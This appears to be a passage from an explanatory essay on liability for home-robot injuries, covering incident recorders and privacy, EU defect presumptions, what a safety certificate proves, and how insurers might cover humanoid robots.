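Cars have recorders that save the last few seconds before a crash, and robots could have them too. But a spill might not trigger one, since the arm hits nothing and the motors register no unusual force. The robot would need to keep its recordings for at least several hours, or let the owner save them with a button. Continuous video of a home is a serious privacy problem, as Stewart points out. A reasonable compromise would be for the robot to encrypt the recordings, store them on board, and overwrite them after a day or two unless someone reports an accident.

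The maker usually controls these records and may not want to share them. Europe's presumption of a defect works well if the maker hides a recording, but the European Union only requires companies to disclose evidence they have. A maker that never recorded anything has nothing to disclose, so it faces the presumption only if a law required the robot to have a recording function. The Machinery Regulation's duty to record safety decisions covers only machines with "self-evolving behaviour". If courts read that phrase narrowly, or treat home robots as household appliances, a maker could benefit from keeping poor records, and the family would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

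### What a certificate proves

The maker will probably show the court a certificate. A certificate for ISO 13482, the home-robot standard, would be good evidence about the robot's hardware but weak evidence about what happened with the pot.

Breaking a mandatory rule hurts a maker's case much more than following one helps it. In Europe, a court may presume that a robot is defective if it breaches such a rule, but it won't presume that a compliant robot is free of defects. A maker can escape liability if a legal requirement itself caused the defect, for example if the robot was unsafe without a lid but the law forbade lids. Voluntary standards aren't legal requirements, so following one doesn't give the maker this defence.

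American courts usually treat compliance with an industry standard as relevant but not decisive. Some states give more weight to compliance with government safety standards, but the federal government has no such standards for home robots. In China, a family could use even the voluntary humanoid standards as evidence of what the industry considers safe.

Courts should consider a robot maker's careful testing, but they shouldn't treat a safety certificate as a full defence, because makers would then have little reason to deal with hazards the standard leaves out.

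### Who insures the robot

Stewart expects that a homeowner's policy might cover a visitor's injury, so the host's insurer could be the first to pay for the boy's treatment, and might then try to recover the money from the maker. The maker's product policy may cover bodily injury, but the insurer probably didn't write it for a product that changes after the sale. Most cyber policies exclude bodily injury, so they might not pay if a hacker had made the robot tip the pot.

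Insurers call cover "silent AI" when the policy neither includes nor excludes harm caused by AI. Customers can assume they are protected at no extra cost until the first big claim, when the insurer disagrees. Stewart says a few insurers sell policies or added clauses specifically for AI. It is unconfirmed whether any insurer has published standard terms for humanoids, so owners may want to ask for written confirmation that their policy covers injuries to guests.

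Insurance for these robots is difficult to price because nobody has a reliable injury rate for them. Car insurers can also rely on most drivers not crashing on the same day, whereas 10,000 robots can receive the same faulty model overnight. If the update led to two burns a day, as in the earlier example, and each claim cost $200,000, a policy with a total limit of $5 million would run out in less than two weeks. The insurer and the maker might also disagree about whether those burns were one event or 25, which can determine how much the insurer pays.

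An insurer could reduce its exposure by requiring the maker to install each update on 100 robots first. At the same rate of burns, those robots would hurt someone about once every 50 days, so a week without an accident would be very weak evidence that the update was safe. A short trial would catch a model that spilled every tenth pot, but for rarer faults the insurer would do better to require lids on pots.
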